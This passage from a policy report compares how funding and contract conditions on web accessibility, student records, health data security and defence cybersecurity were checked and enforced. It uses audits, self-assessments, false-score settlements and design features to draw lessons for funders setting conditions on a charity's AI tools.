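In May 2024 HHS made meeting WCAG 2.1 level AA on websites and apps a condition of its funding for organisations such as hospitals, clinics and welfare agencies. The condition also covers content that recipients provide "through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so it applies when a clinic uses another company's booking page. A month earlier the Justice Department had set the same standard for state and local governments under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers those governments whether or not they receive federal money.

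Both departments allowed two or three years to prepare. In spring 2026 each added a year, shortly before its first deadline.

| Organisation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with a population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS recipients with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
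| HHS recipients with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

The providers' case rested on money and skills. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) cites the National League of Cities, which had heard of one-off quotes of $10,000 to $20,000 for repairing websites and PDFs. That is 20 to 40 times the annual price of accessiBe's small plan, which helps to explain why a small organisation would be tempted by an overlay. One city of about 275,000 people expected to need 1,300 hours of staff time. Federally funded health centres said some of them could not make their sites usable with only a keyboard and would have to pay outside firms.

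One school association warned the Justice Department that a rushed deadline could lead schools to tick boxes instead of making lasting changes, according to the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). That is plausible, since a school with a month left and no expert on its staff is likely to buy an accessibility overlay.

Much of this evidence is thin. The National Association of Counties heard from only 18 counties and concluded that the government's cost estimates were about right or too high. The counties complained that they had not budgeted for the work. In Britain, 276 organisations answered GDS's survey after being tested. About half named funding as a barrier, but just as many named lack of awareness of the rules, and a third said their own leaders did not support the work. Another year would do little for organisations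 without that support. The duty had long applied to British sites when GDS found faults on nearly all of them, which suggests that time alone does not produce accessible websites.

In 2024 HHS estimated that its web rules would bring benefits worth about $1.27 billion a year, against costs of $935 million. If those estimates are right, a year's delay probably loses more than it saves. HHS accepted that disabled people might have to wait longer for access, but it thought the risk of lawsuits against unprepared recipients mattered more. It also pointed to a newer risk that recipients may be using generative AI to write web pages that disabled people cannot use. The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD 2026) opposed the extension.

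HHS's worry about lawsuits shows how much clients' right to sue strengthens a condition. Disabled people can sue a recipient under Section 504, so HHS could not just leave the deadline unenforced. It had to change the date publicly and give its reasons. A condition that only the funder can enforce may lapse without announcement, as happened with school desegregation in the early 1970s.

Accessibility organisations told the White House budget office that a delay would penalise institutions that had worked towards the deadline. The Justice Department replied that the delay penalised nobody, because it mainly relieved institutions that were not ready and left the requirements unchanged. Strictly speaking this is right, but it leaves out what the two groups spent. Coates' Canons' *Deadlines to Comply with ADA Web Accessibility Requirements Extended by One Year* (2026) describes local governments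 that had been working on their sites for months when the deadline was moved in the last week before it. Suppose one clinic paid $20,000 in 2025 to repair its site and a similar clinic waited. The second clinic has kept its $20,000 for an extra year, and may never have to spend it all, because HHS said it might use the extra time to propose changes to the requirements.

The first clinic does have a site that more patients can use, and it faces less risk from a lawsuit because Section 504's general duties applied throughout. But at the next deadline, both clinics will remember that the second benefited from waiting. In the cost model described earlier, each postponement makes the provider think the funder is less likely to act.

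The associations of counties and cities had both suggested a less damaging compromise, in which an organisation would have a set period to correct a fault before being found in violation. This resembles the 12 weeks that GDS allows. It would have kept the original deadline for organisations that were ready and given the others a specific list of things to fix. The associations also wanted an extension, and an exemption for places with fewer than 10,000 people. The departments granted only a one-year extension.

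### How outsiders could see the failures

GDS could test 1,151 websites remotely because both the standard and the pages were public. The standard also has to stay the same long enough for providers to meet it. The Justice Department complained that the official text of WCAG 2.1 links to guidance on assessing compliance that can change without notice. If so, a government could finish its work and then find that the test had changed. Updating the standard openly avoids this problem. For example, GDS began testing against WCAG 2.2, which adds six criteria, in October 2024.

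Automated testing made checks on this scale affordable, but on its own it would have missed many faults. GDS's testers looked by hand for five of the ten most common kinds of fault in the simpler tests, such as menus that do not respond to a keyboard. Those five made up about 43% of all the faults. A provider that ran only an automated scan could get a clean result and still have a site that some people cannot use. Few federal agencies ask disabled people to try a product before release. Between 12% and 17% told GSA that they did, depending on the type of technology.

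There is less evidence for naming the organisations that fail. GSA publishes scores for every agency and lists those that did not reply, yet in the assessment's third year the average score was still below 2 out of 5 and 43 agencies did not reply. GDS sends its findings to the owner, sets a date, tests again and passes unresolved cases to a regulator, but its summary names no failing organisation. Some organisations replied only when GDS told them it was about to refer them to a regulator. The two systems differ in many ways, but a private notice followed by a second test appears to have achieved more than a public score that nobody verifies.

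The charity's AI tools are harder to test this way because they are not on the open web, so the county would need the charity or its vendor to give it access. It could then test the notes tool much as GDS tests websites, by running the same recorded practice interviews through it every few months and counting the errors. The county would first have to publish what counts as an error, so that the charity could run the same test before the county did.

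## Data protection and security conditions

Data protection is more like AI than web accessibility is, because outsiders cannot see most of the work. They cannot tell who opens a hospital's patient files or whether anyone has considered how a thief might reach them. Funders and regulators have therefore asked for documents about the work, such as a risk analysis, a yearly return or a security score. When outsiders checked the work behind these documents, they usually found large gaps. In 2016 and 2017, American auditors asked 63 health organisations for their risk analyses and judged nine of them adequate.

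### Student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) is purely a funding condition. It denies federal education money to any school or college that has a policy or practice of releasing students' records without consent or refusing to let parents see them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Education Department's Student Privacy Policy Office investigates complaints. If a school refuses to correct a violation, the department can withhold its funding or end its eligibility.

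Families cannot sue under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student sued a university whose staff had told the state's teacher licensing office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. The Department of Justice argued that FERPA's wording regulates what the Education Department may fund and gives students no personal rights. The Supreme Court agreed, and the Education Department's threat to end funding became the main sanction.

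As of 2025, the department had never carried out that threat. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it had not imposed a financial penalty on any institution in the Act's first half-century. Part of the reason, according to HuffPost, is that a school would be penalized only if it showed a pattern of violations and then refused to correct them after the department told it to.

A school that always complies when the department writes to it would never reach the final stage, where penalties apply, so the absence of penalties does not prove that schools ignore the law. But such a school has little reason to prevent the first breach, and the correction does not help the student whose record it released, because nobody can make the information private again.

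In early 2026 the department came closer to using the sanction, in a dispute over parents' access to records. It found California's education department in violation for preventing parents from learning about their children's gender transitions at school. Eden (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports the Trump administration, says this is the first finding of its kind and that California could lose all its federal funding. Because the department has been lenient for five decades and this threat concerns a politically contested subject, other schools can infer little from it about whether the department would punish them for handling records carelessly.

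FERPA also applies to software companies only indirectly. Ogletree Deakins notes that schools usually bind their vendors to the Act by contract, as our charity would have to do with the vendor of its notes tool. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen password to copy the records of millions of pupils from PowerSchool, whose software American schools use to manage enrolment and grades. A small school district could make PowerSchool promise confidentiality in a contract, but it could not tell from the contract whether the company protected its support system with more than a password.

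### The risk analysis that health providers owe

American health privacy law is regulation rather than a funding condition, so it binds most health care providers whoever pays them. It is a useful comparison because it requires an internal process much like the one an AI condition would require, and because the regulator checked a random sample of organisations.

The rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). They cover providers, health insurers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. Each organisation must accurately and thoroughly analyse the risks to the electronic patient information it holds. It must find everywhere it keeps the information, list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each event would be, and update the analysis when circumstances change. It must then reduce the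 risks to a reasonable level, which the rules call risk management.

If a clinic used the same notes tool as our charity, its risk analysis would have to cover the recordings on the vendor's servers as well as the finished notes. It would also have to consider a stolen laptop, a former employee whose account still worked, and a vendor that kept recordings longer than promised. The clinic would then have to address each serious risk. The analysis is useful only if it leads to changes, and the document alone doesn't show whether anyone acted on it.

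The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes audits of 41 business associates and 166 providers, insurers and similar bodies. The office drew organisations at random from groups that differed in type, size and location. It gave them ten business days to send documents, then rated each on a scale from 1, full compliance, to 5, no evidence of a serious attempt. A typical 4 was a set of policies copied straight from a trade association's template. The table counts ratings of 1 and 2 as adequate.

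| Duty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice on the website | 59 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 73% |
| Tell patients about a data breach on time | 67 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 71% |
| Include the required content in the privacy notice | 2 | 34 | 40 | 11 | 16 | 35% |
| Include the required content in breach letters | 14 | 15 | 24 | 38 | 7 | 28% |
| Give patients access to their records | 1 | 10 | 27 | 54 | 11 | 11% |
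| Analyse security risks | 0 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 14% |
| Manage security risks | 2 | 2 | 15 | 28 | 16 | 6% |
| Analyse security risks (business associates) | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 17% |
| Manage security risks (business associates) | 0 | 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 12% |

The office assessed 103 organisations on the first five duties, a few of which did not apply to every organisation, and 63 on the next two. Organisations did best on duties that took only a glance to check, by looking for a link on a home page or a date on a letter. They did much worse on what the notice or letter had to contain, although patients could read both. They did worst on managing security risks, which nobody outside the organisation could see.

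The risk analysis files contain many of the forms of paper compliance described earlier. Organisations sent policy manuals bought from a third party, with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Some sent irrelevant papers, including a document about patients' prescription coverage. Others assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule, as accessiBe's customers may have done with their plug-in. Many had paid outside firms to do the analysis, but their work was often inadequate too.

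Some of the poor results came from misunderstanding. Of the 56 organisations that replied to their draft results on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread the law or the request for documents. The audit also looked only at documents, so a clinic with careful staff but untidy records would score badly, and one with good documents could score well even if its staff never used them.

A payment programme had also shaped how providers documented security risks. Medicare and Medicaid paid extra to hospitals and doctors who adopted certified electronic record systems, on condition that they analysed the security risks of those systems. Organisations with some evidence of managing risk commonly sent auditors the paperwork from this programme, which left out patient data held outside the certified system. These providers had met the payment conditions and gone no further, like the Southern school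 boards that desegregated only as far as their grants required.

*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, a November 2024 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that the audits had covered only eight of 180 requirements. None of the eight concerned technical safeguards, such as controls on who can log in, or physical ones, such as locked server rooms. The Office for Civil Rights did not require organisations to fix the problems it found, and it did not check whether they had. It opened further reviews of three of the more than 70 organisations with serious problems. It had done no audits since 2017 because it lacked money.

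The Office for Civil Rights rejected the recommendation that it make sure organisations correct their faults on time. It said the audits were voluntary and meant to help, so demanding corrections might discourage organisations from taking part. It also said the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that paying a penalty does not remove the duty to comply. The inspectors' argument is stronger. Britain's website testers went back to check whether owners had fixed the faults and found that they mostly had, while the American health auditors listed faults but did not follow up.

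A third round of HIPAA compliance audits began in December 2024, covering 50 organisations and the rules most relevant to hacking, according to The HIPAA Journal's *OCR's Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway*. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) also investigates after breaches. In April 2026 HHS announced settlements with four organisations over ransomware attacks that exposed the data of more than 427,000 people. Investigators found that none of the four had done an accurate and thorough risk analysis. Together they paid $1,165,000, less than $3 for each person affected, and agreed to two years of monitoring.

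The organisations had reported those attacks in 2020 and 2021, so the penalty came between four and six years later. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, describes a settlement that Lehigh Valley Health Network, a Pennsylvania hospital group, reached in October 2026 over an attack in February 2023. Patients had already won a separate settlement through a class action. In data protection, as in accessibility, a lawsuit can get results faster than the regulator.

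### England's yearly return

In England, the NHS Standard Contract requires providers to complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, an online self-assessment introduced in 2018. Any organisation with access to NHS patient data or systems, including hospitals, care homes, charities and software suppliers, must complete it every year. The questions cover topics such as staff training, passwords and software updates. NHS England publishes each organisation's result, for example "standards met" or "approaching standards". Large NHS bodies, but not small providers, must also have auditors review part of their answers.

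There is little published evidence on whether the answers are accurate, and the best of it predates the toolkit. In 2016 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health and care services, visited 60 hospitals, surgeries and dental practices for its review *Safe data, safe care*. Many sites had policies on data security, but daily practice did not necessarily follow them.

The following May, a computer worm called WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. The National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its security advice. NHS Digital, then the health service's technology agency, had tested 88 trusts on site before the attack, and none had passed. By early 2018 it had tested 200, and all had failed. The standard was demanding, and some trusts failed only because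 they had not installed software updates, but that was the weakness WannaCry had exploited.

These tests show how little a funder could infer from a trust's return. They do not show that trusts lied in their returns, because the tests and the returns covered different things. The government responded with a better questionnaire with clearer standards and more auditing of large bodies, but it did not extend on-site testing to the many small organisations that also hold patient data.

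A provider's own return can leave out its software suppliers, as the case of Advanced shows. NHS staff used Advanced's software for the 111 telephone advice line and for patients' records. In August 2022 hackers entered its systems through a customer account that had no multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. They took personal information about 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care at home. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025.

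Advanced could truthfully have said that it used multi-factor authentication, because many of its systems had it, but the attackers got in through an account that did not. The regulator also found gaps in how the company scanned for weaknesses and installed updates. It imposed the fine under general data protection law, which binds suppliers directly, and nobody had to prove that a toolkit return was false. It reduced the fine from a proposed £6.09 million, partly because Advanced had worked closely with the police, the NHS and the national cyber security agency after the attack.

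Since the 2024–25 return, NHS trusts and other large bodies have completed a different toolkit, based on the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. Previously, they mostly had to provide evidence such as a policy or a training figure. The framework sets out results, such as controlling who can access important systems, with signs of good and bad practice, and each organisation judges how far it has achieved them. One stated aim is to discourage box-ticking.

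The change makes it harder to comply simply by buying a manual, but it also gives an organisation more room to overrate its own security. Central government has used the same framework with independent assessors. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that they examined 58 critical government computer systems in 2023–24 and found significant gaps. If the NHS wants a similarly frank assessment, the auditors will matter more than the wording of the requirements. Small providers still use a version of the older questionnaire, so an English homelessness charity with an NHS contract would mostly be assessing itself.

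### Defence contractors and the security score

The US Defense Department has gone further than any of these bodies in trying to replace self-assessment. It buys from 220,000 to 300,000 companies, many of them small manufacturers. Some hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings, which is not secret but the government wants to protect. Since the end of 2017, a contract clause has required those companies to follow NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard with 110 security requirements, including limiting who can log in, encrypting data, keeping records of activity and training staff.

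For years the department relied on contractors' own statements that they met the security requirements. A contractor that had not met a requirement could satisfy the clause with a written plan to meet it later. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that a small group of contractors it examined did not consistently carry out required controls, including multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and fixing known weaknesses. The department's contracting officers had not checked whether they did. A 2023 summary of five audits also reported that officials had failed to check.

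From November 2020, contractors had to score their self-assessments and file the scores in a government database. Each score starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so it can fall to −203. This made contractors' answers comparable, but they still calculated their own scores.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The average score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026, but a score of 51 still means at least 12 unmet requirements, more than eight years after the duty to meet them began. The share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

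### Sending in outside assessors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds a check that contractors are meeting duties they already had. Its levels depend on how sensitive the information is. At the lowest level, companies assess themselves each year against 15 basic requirements. Most companies with controlled information would need an outside assessor to confirm every three years that they meet all 110 requirements, and a senior official to affirm each year that they still do. For the most sensitive work, government assessors would carry out a further check.

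The department planned four phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and mainly required self-assessment. The second, with outside assessors, was due a year later, but the department suspended it in July 2026.

The plan's costs were large for a small company. The department estimated in 2024 that a small firm would spend about $105,000 over three years on an outside assessment and yearly affirmations, compared with about $37,000 if it assessed itself. The estimate excluded the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors already had to meet them. Firms surveyed by CyberSheath spent an average of $155,204 a year complying with the defence security rules. On these figures, an outside assessment would cost a small firm about $22,500 a year more than a self-assessment, much less than the security work, though not all the surveyed firms were small.

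There were also too few assessors. The department expected roughly 80,000 companies to need an assessment, but *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only around 100 assessors, and that experts thought thousands were necessary to shorten waits and reduce fees. If the assessments were spread over three years, each assessor would have to complete about five a week. In January 2025 the inspector general had also found faults in how the programme authorised assessors. A funder that required independent tests of AI from every charity would face the same shortage, since people who can test a ranking tool are probably rarer than people who can check a password policy.

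When it suspended the second phase, the department cited reports from the Small Business Administration and said the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) also quotes a university security expert who thought the more likely reason was that too few contractors would be ready by November. Both explanations can be true, and only 1% of CyberSheath's respondents felt completely prepared.

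When a company leaves because it cannot afford an assessment, the department loses if the company's security was good and perhaps gains if it was poor. Departures alone do not show which kind left. *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that more than half of the contractors and others who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause, but these were mostly companies that would have had to pay. Among CyberSheath's respondents, 90% favoured a legal minimum standard for security, and 77% said that budgets were adequate or more than adequate. Their complaint was that the rules were hard to carry out, and 74% wanted an easier process. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) explains that universities that do defence research asked for more flexible requirements and more access to the department's experts.

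Supporters of the programme object that the pause leaves the government relying on scores it had learned to distrust. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. She helped to create the programme, so she has a stake in it, but the fall in contractors' confidence supports her argument. The survey that recorded the fall took place in May 2026, two months before the suspension, when contractors still expected assessors in November. A company that expects an outsider to recalculate its score has a reason to recalculate it first. If that is why confidence fell, the programme was already giving contractors a more accurate view of their own security before most had met an assessor. The survey cannot prove this, because each year's sample may contain different companies.

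The security clause and the self-assessments remain in force. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the department told its officials to remove the outside assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts. In the meantime, the government will assess selected contractors itself. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October.

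Contractors that had already paid for a certificate now compete with others that waited. Clinics that repaired their websites before the government moved the accessibility deadline are in a similar position. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes an October survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which most respondents already had certification or were still working towards it, and most had not changed their spending. The respondents were probably more committed to certification than average, and large contractors may be requiring their suppliers to have certificates. Still, a condition can continue to affect companies for a while after the funder stops enforcing it, if they expect enforcement to resume.

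### When the score was false

In 2021 the Justice Department began a campaign under the False Claims Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. Several settlements show how far a contractor's documents could differ from its actual systems.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the true score as −142 and found that the company had fully met only 22% of the requirements. The company did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Until then, nothing in the database showed that the score was wrong. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025.

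Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle government allegations involving 15 contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The government alleged that the university had not met required security controls and had given false dates for when it would meet them. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 to settle government allegations that a security score of 98 described an invented computing environment instead of the laboratory that did the work. The university had argued that the research was not sensitive, and the settlement did not resolve that question.

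The case closest to a contracted public service is a New York State scheme that used federal money to help tenants who had fallen behind on rent. In 2021 the state paid the consulting firm Guidehouse to run it, and a subcontractor, Nan McKay and Associates, supplied the website. The contract required security tests before launch, but neither firm completed them. The site opened on 1 June, and the state closed it about 12 hours later because applicants' personal information had appeared on the internet. In 2024 the two firms paid a total of $11.3 million.

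That condition had much of what an AI condition would need. It was specific, it passed down the chain from the state to the firm that built the software, and it required a test before the public relied on the product. Nobody checked that the test had taken place. A funder that had asked to see the results before 1 June could have stopped the launch, which would have protected the tenants better than a settlement three years later.

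In all four cases, someone with inside knowledge brought the claim, including the former chief information officer of a university laboratory at Penn State and the head of security at MORSECORP. Settlements come only from cases that such people noticed and were willing to pursue, so we cannot tell from them how many other scores are wrong. Small charities may have nobody whose job would reveal a false claim. If one caseworker runs the notes tool and the director signs the report, the only person who could report a false claim may be the one who skipped the checks.

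### What each document proved

The documents in these four systems differ mainly in who produced them and how closely anyone compared them with practice.

| Document | Who judges it | What it established | What closer checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| School's contract with a vendor | The school | The vendor had promised to protect records | Little, because the funder had never imposed a penalty |
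| Health provider's risk analysis | The provider, unless the regulator asks for it | Someone had written about risks, or bought a manual | Nine of 63 were adequate |
| NHS toolkit return | The provider, plus auditors at large bodies | The provider knew what the NHS expected | Few published checks; under the older system, all 200 trusts tested on site had failed |
| Defence contractor's score | The contractor | The contractor had claimed a particular level of security | One reported 104 when the true score was −142 |
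| Defence security certificate | An outside assessor | The assessed systems met the requirements at the time | Too new for a comparison with later breaches |

Only the certificate is evidence about the systems themselves. The contractor chooses and pays the assessor, as polluting plants in Gujarat once did, although the programme bars an assessor from checking a company it has recently advised. The certificate covers only the systems that the contractor placed within its scope, and it lasts three years, which is a limitation for software. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the programme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to a source cited by SC Media.

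Her objection applies even more strongly to AI, because the vendor of our charity's notes tool could replace the underlying model a week after an assessor approved the tool, and the charity would still hold a valid certificate.

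## Which design features go with real compliance

A certificate that stays valid after a vendor replaces its model is badly designed, and a funder can learn from older regimes how to avoid such flaws. The table compares eight of these regimes. Southern schools, Medicare hospitals, government contractors and British public websites all changed in ways that outsiders could observe. In the other four, either closer checks found much more compliance on paper than in practice, or the scheme was too new to judge. HEW is the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and GDS is Britain's Government Digital Service.

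| Regime | Money against cost | Standard | Visible from outside? | Who checks | When | Sanction in practice | Help with costs | Changed practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern schools, 1966 | Grant worth 17% of spending, against fierce resistance | Clear share of Black pupils to move | Yes | HEW | Before payment, then yearly | HEW delayed or ended money for over 20% of districts | The grant itself | Yes, up to the required share |
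| Medicare hospitals, 1966 | Large, lasting income | Clear rule on rooms, wards and doctors | Yes, on a visit | HEW inspectors | Before payment | No Medicare money | Medicare income | Yes on open segregation, less on admissions |
| Contractor reviews, 1970s | All government contracts | Goals that each company set | Partly, in staffing returns | Government officials | After award | Negotiated changes | Some advice | Yes, modest and lasting |
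| UK website monitoring | No payment at stake | Clear technical criteria | Yes | GDS | After launch | Letter from the regulator | List of faults, advice | Yes, on the faults listed |
| US health privacy | No payment at stake | "Accurate and thorough" analysis | No | Health department, small sample | After the event | Few penalties, mostly after breaches | Bonus for secure record systems | Little: 9 of 63 analyses adequate |
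| NHS toolkit | Access to NHS contracts | Questions on policies and training | Only the rating | Provider, plus auditors at large bodies | Yearly | Published rating | Provider pays | Little evidence |
| Defence self-assessment | Whole contract, against costly security work | 110 clear requirements | No | Contractor | Before award | A few fraud settlements | Contractor pays | Weak: average score 51 out of 110 |
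| Defence certification | The same, plus an assessor's fee | The same 110 | Only the certificate | Assessor the contractor chooses and pays | Before award | None, because the department suspended it | Contractor pays | Too new to tell |

### What eight cases can prove

If each of eight design features were simply present or absent, they could combine in 256 ways, but the table has only eight combinations. Nobody assigned designs to regimes at random, and the successful regimes had several features at once. Medicare offered a large payment, a simple rule, government inspectors and a firm deadline, so we can't tell from the hospitals' response which of these mattered most.

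Political will varied along with design. The officials who wanted hospitals to desegregate in 1966 wrote a simple rule and also sent hundreds of people to enforce it. Reviews of government contractors make it possible to partly separate the two, because the government kept broadly the same legal powers while its enthusiasm fell. Kalev and Dobbin followed 814 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared each with itself over time, controlling for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

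When a company was first reviewed in the 1970s, the review raised the odds that a given manager was a Black man by about 28%, a white woman by 34% and a Black woman by 18%. First reviews between 1981 and 1992 raised the odds for white women by about 8% and had no clear effect for Black men or Black women. Even the 1970s gains were small in absolute terms. Black men held 1.3% of management jobs in the average workplace in 1971, and a 28% rise in the odds would take that to about 1.7%.

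The review design thus achieved little without officials who believed in it. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the officials chose which companies to review and may have chosen differently in the two periods. CLEAR's *Review Protocol*, a page from the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, lists a study of contractor reviews and lawsuits with the rating "Low Causal Evidence".

The table also favours duties that people can see. An inspector can easily see whether patients of different races share a ward, which makes the rule easier to enforce and its effects easier to measure. By contrast, some clinics may have become more careful with patient records after the health privacy audits without anyone recording it. Visible changes can also make a success look larger than it was. In *Imposing Policy on Reluctant Actors*, the 2023 revision of their hospital study, Anderson and colleagues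 write that their finding of no effect on Black infant deaths fits accounts of the campaign as producing only cosmetic changes.

These limits affect some features more than others, because some have support from experiments or close statistical comparisons, while for others the only evidence is that they appear repeatedly in the regimes that worked. The order below is roughly from best supported to least.

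### Where experiments support the design

The evidence is strongest for a checker whom the provider neither chooses nor pays. In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed who selected and paid pollution auditors, among other things, and false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under the old and new arrangements at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not picked them, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than the auditors' character.

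The old arrangement already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, the state recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But the plants still paid the auditors, at an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. That was less than proper readings cost at most plants, which suggests that some auditors never took them. A funder that sees charities buying bias tests for much less than a competent test costs has similar reason to suspect that some of the testing was never done.

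Independent checking can still fail if the government doesn't act on the findings. American health privacy auditors worked for the government and judged clinics' documents frankly, but the government did not require clinics to fix the problems or check them again. In Gujarat, the regulator penalised plants far above the pollution limit most harshly, and those plants cut their pollution the most.

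The next feature is a standard that sets a testable result, backed by enough money. Cascio and colleagues found that larger grants moved Southern school boards just past token desegregation, which was about what HEW required. From 1966 HEW also required some mixing of teachers. Each extra $100 per pupil made a district about 7 percentage points more likely to have a Black teacher working alongside white ones, although that estimate is less certain. The researchers compared districts with different grants, not different standards, so the support for a clear target is indirect and rests on where the boards stopped.

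School districts' tendency to stop at the threshold also shows the limits of this design. Researchers roughly estimate that an extra $100 per pupil raised the share of Black pupils in desegregated schools by only about 0.2 percentage points across the average district. In theory, a threshold could even do harm, because a board that would have desegregated further anyway could use the new money to help pay for keeping its remaining schools separate. Precise requirements don't guarantee compliance either. Defence contractors have 110 specific requirements and an exact scoring method, yet the average company still falls well short by its own scoring.

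The case for small, frequent sanctions rests partly on experimental evidence. In Olken's study of Indonesian roads, making an audit certain reduced missing expenditures. This supports making consequences likely, but it doesn't show that they should be small. None of the eight regimes routinely imposed small penalties. HEW came closest when it delayed money for school districts.

Repeated reviews of contractors may improve compliance even when penalties are rare. Kalev and Dobbin found that each additional review was associated with about 3% higher odds that a manager was a Black man or a Black woman. Officials could bar a company from government work, but a GAO report titled *Equal Employment Opportunity* found that they settled violations by working with the contractor and recommended formal proceedings only if the contractor failed to correct them.

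Two cases count against small sanctions and frequent checks. Medicare threatened hospitals with one very large loss and got faster results than any other regime in the table. When Gujarat doubled its routine inspections, plants' compliance barely improved. The practical argument for small sanctions is that funders will use them. A county might not close its only shelter over an untested ranking tool, but it can withhold one month's software costs. If the loss is small, though, the chance of a check has to be high. By 2016 the Labor Department was reviewing only about 2% of contractors' workplaces a year, or each workplace about once in 50 years, according to GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016).

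### What studies of workplaces add

A funder can also require the provider to make somebody responsible for results. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared seven kinds of diversity programme at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Workplaces that gave a person or committee the task of monitoring progress later made the broadest gains for white women, Black women and Black men in management. Training managers about bias, or grading them on diversity, did little by itself, but both worked better where somebody was responsible for the results.

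Laboratory findings about accountability may not hold in real workplaces. In experiments, people assigning jobs show less bias when they know someone will review their decisions, but in real companies, grading managers on diversity was among the least effective programmes. A funder that required every caseworker to take a course on AI, or to receive feedback on their use of it, might therefore change very little if nobody in the charity had the job of acting on any problems that came up.

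The rules for government contractors specified what the responsible person needed, including authority, resources and access to top management. Without those, the post can be symbolic. Kalev and colleagues cite research by Edelman and Petterson, who found that equal opportunity departments increased diversity only by expanding recruitment. At our charity, an "AI lead" without the power to reduce caseloads could not give caseworkers time to check their notes. Similarly, *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders* argues that written policies often have little effect, and that giving managers a part in recruiting and mentoring works better.

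Companies chose whether to create these specialist posts, and those that wanted to change may have been more likely to create them. Some history suggests that the posts also had an effect of their own. In *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, Kelly and Dobbin describe how companies hired specialists in the 1970s, when enforcement was active and the rules were unclear. When the Reagan administration cut enforcement, those specialists had an interest in keeping the affirmative action programmes, and many of the programmes survived.

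An outside condition can strengthen the person in charge against their own colleagues. Cascio and colleagues suggest that some school boards may have used federal pressure as political cover for desegregating more than the law required. But the person in charge still has to want the change, and a funder can't ensure that by requiring a name on a form. In 1965 the US Commission on Civil Rights found that the pace of hospital desegregation depended mainly on local factors such as the administrator or the board.

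Letting service users complain or sue also has some support. In Kalev and Dobbin's study, each additional discrimination lawsuit against a company went with a rise of about 2% in the odds that a manager was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. The effect was smaller than that of a 1970s review, but it did not fade when the government changed. A president can redirect inspectors within months but cannot remove judges, so a route that clients can use themselves offers some protection if a funder loses interest.

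Lawsuits can also backfire. Kalev and Dobbin cite a study by Skaggs in which women's share of management jobs fell at supermarket companies after they lost or settled a discrimination case, possibly in retaliation. More important for AI, people can complain only about what they notice. An employee usually knows who got the promotion, but a homeless person doesn't know where the charity's tool ranked them, or even that it exists. Hospital inspections after 1967 relied largely on complaints, and segregation by admission went on for years. In New York City, most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department that could act on them.

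### What recurs in the successful cases

The main argument for requiring compliance before payment comes from Medicare. The rule covered every hospital at once, so there is no comparison group. But Southern hospitals desegregated more in the three months before the deadline than in almost two years under the Civil Rights Act, which is hard to explain without the payment condition.

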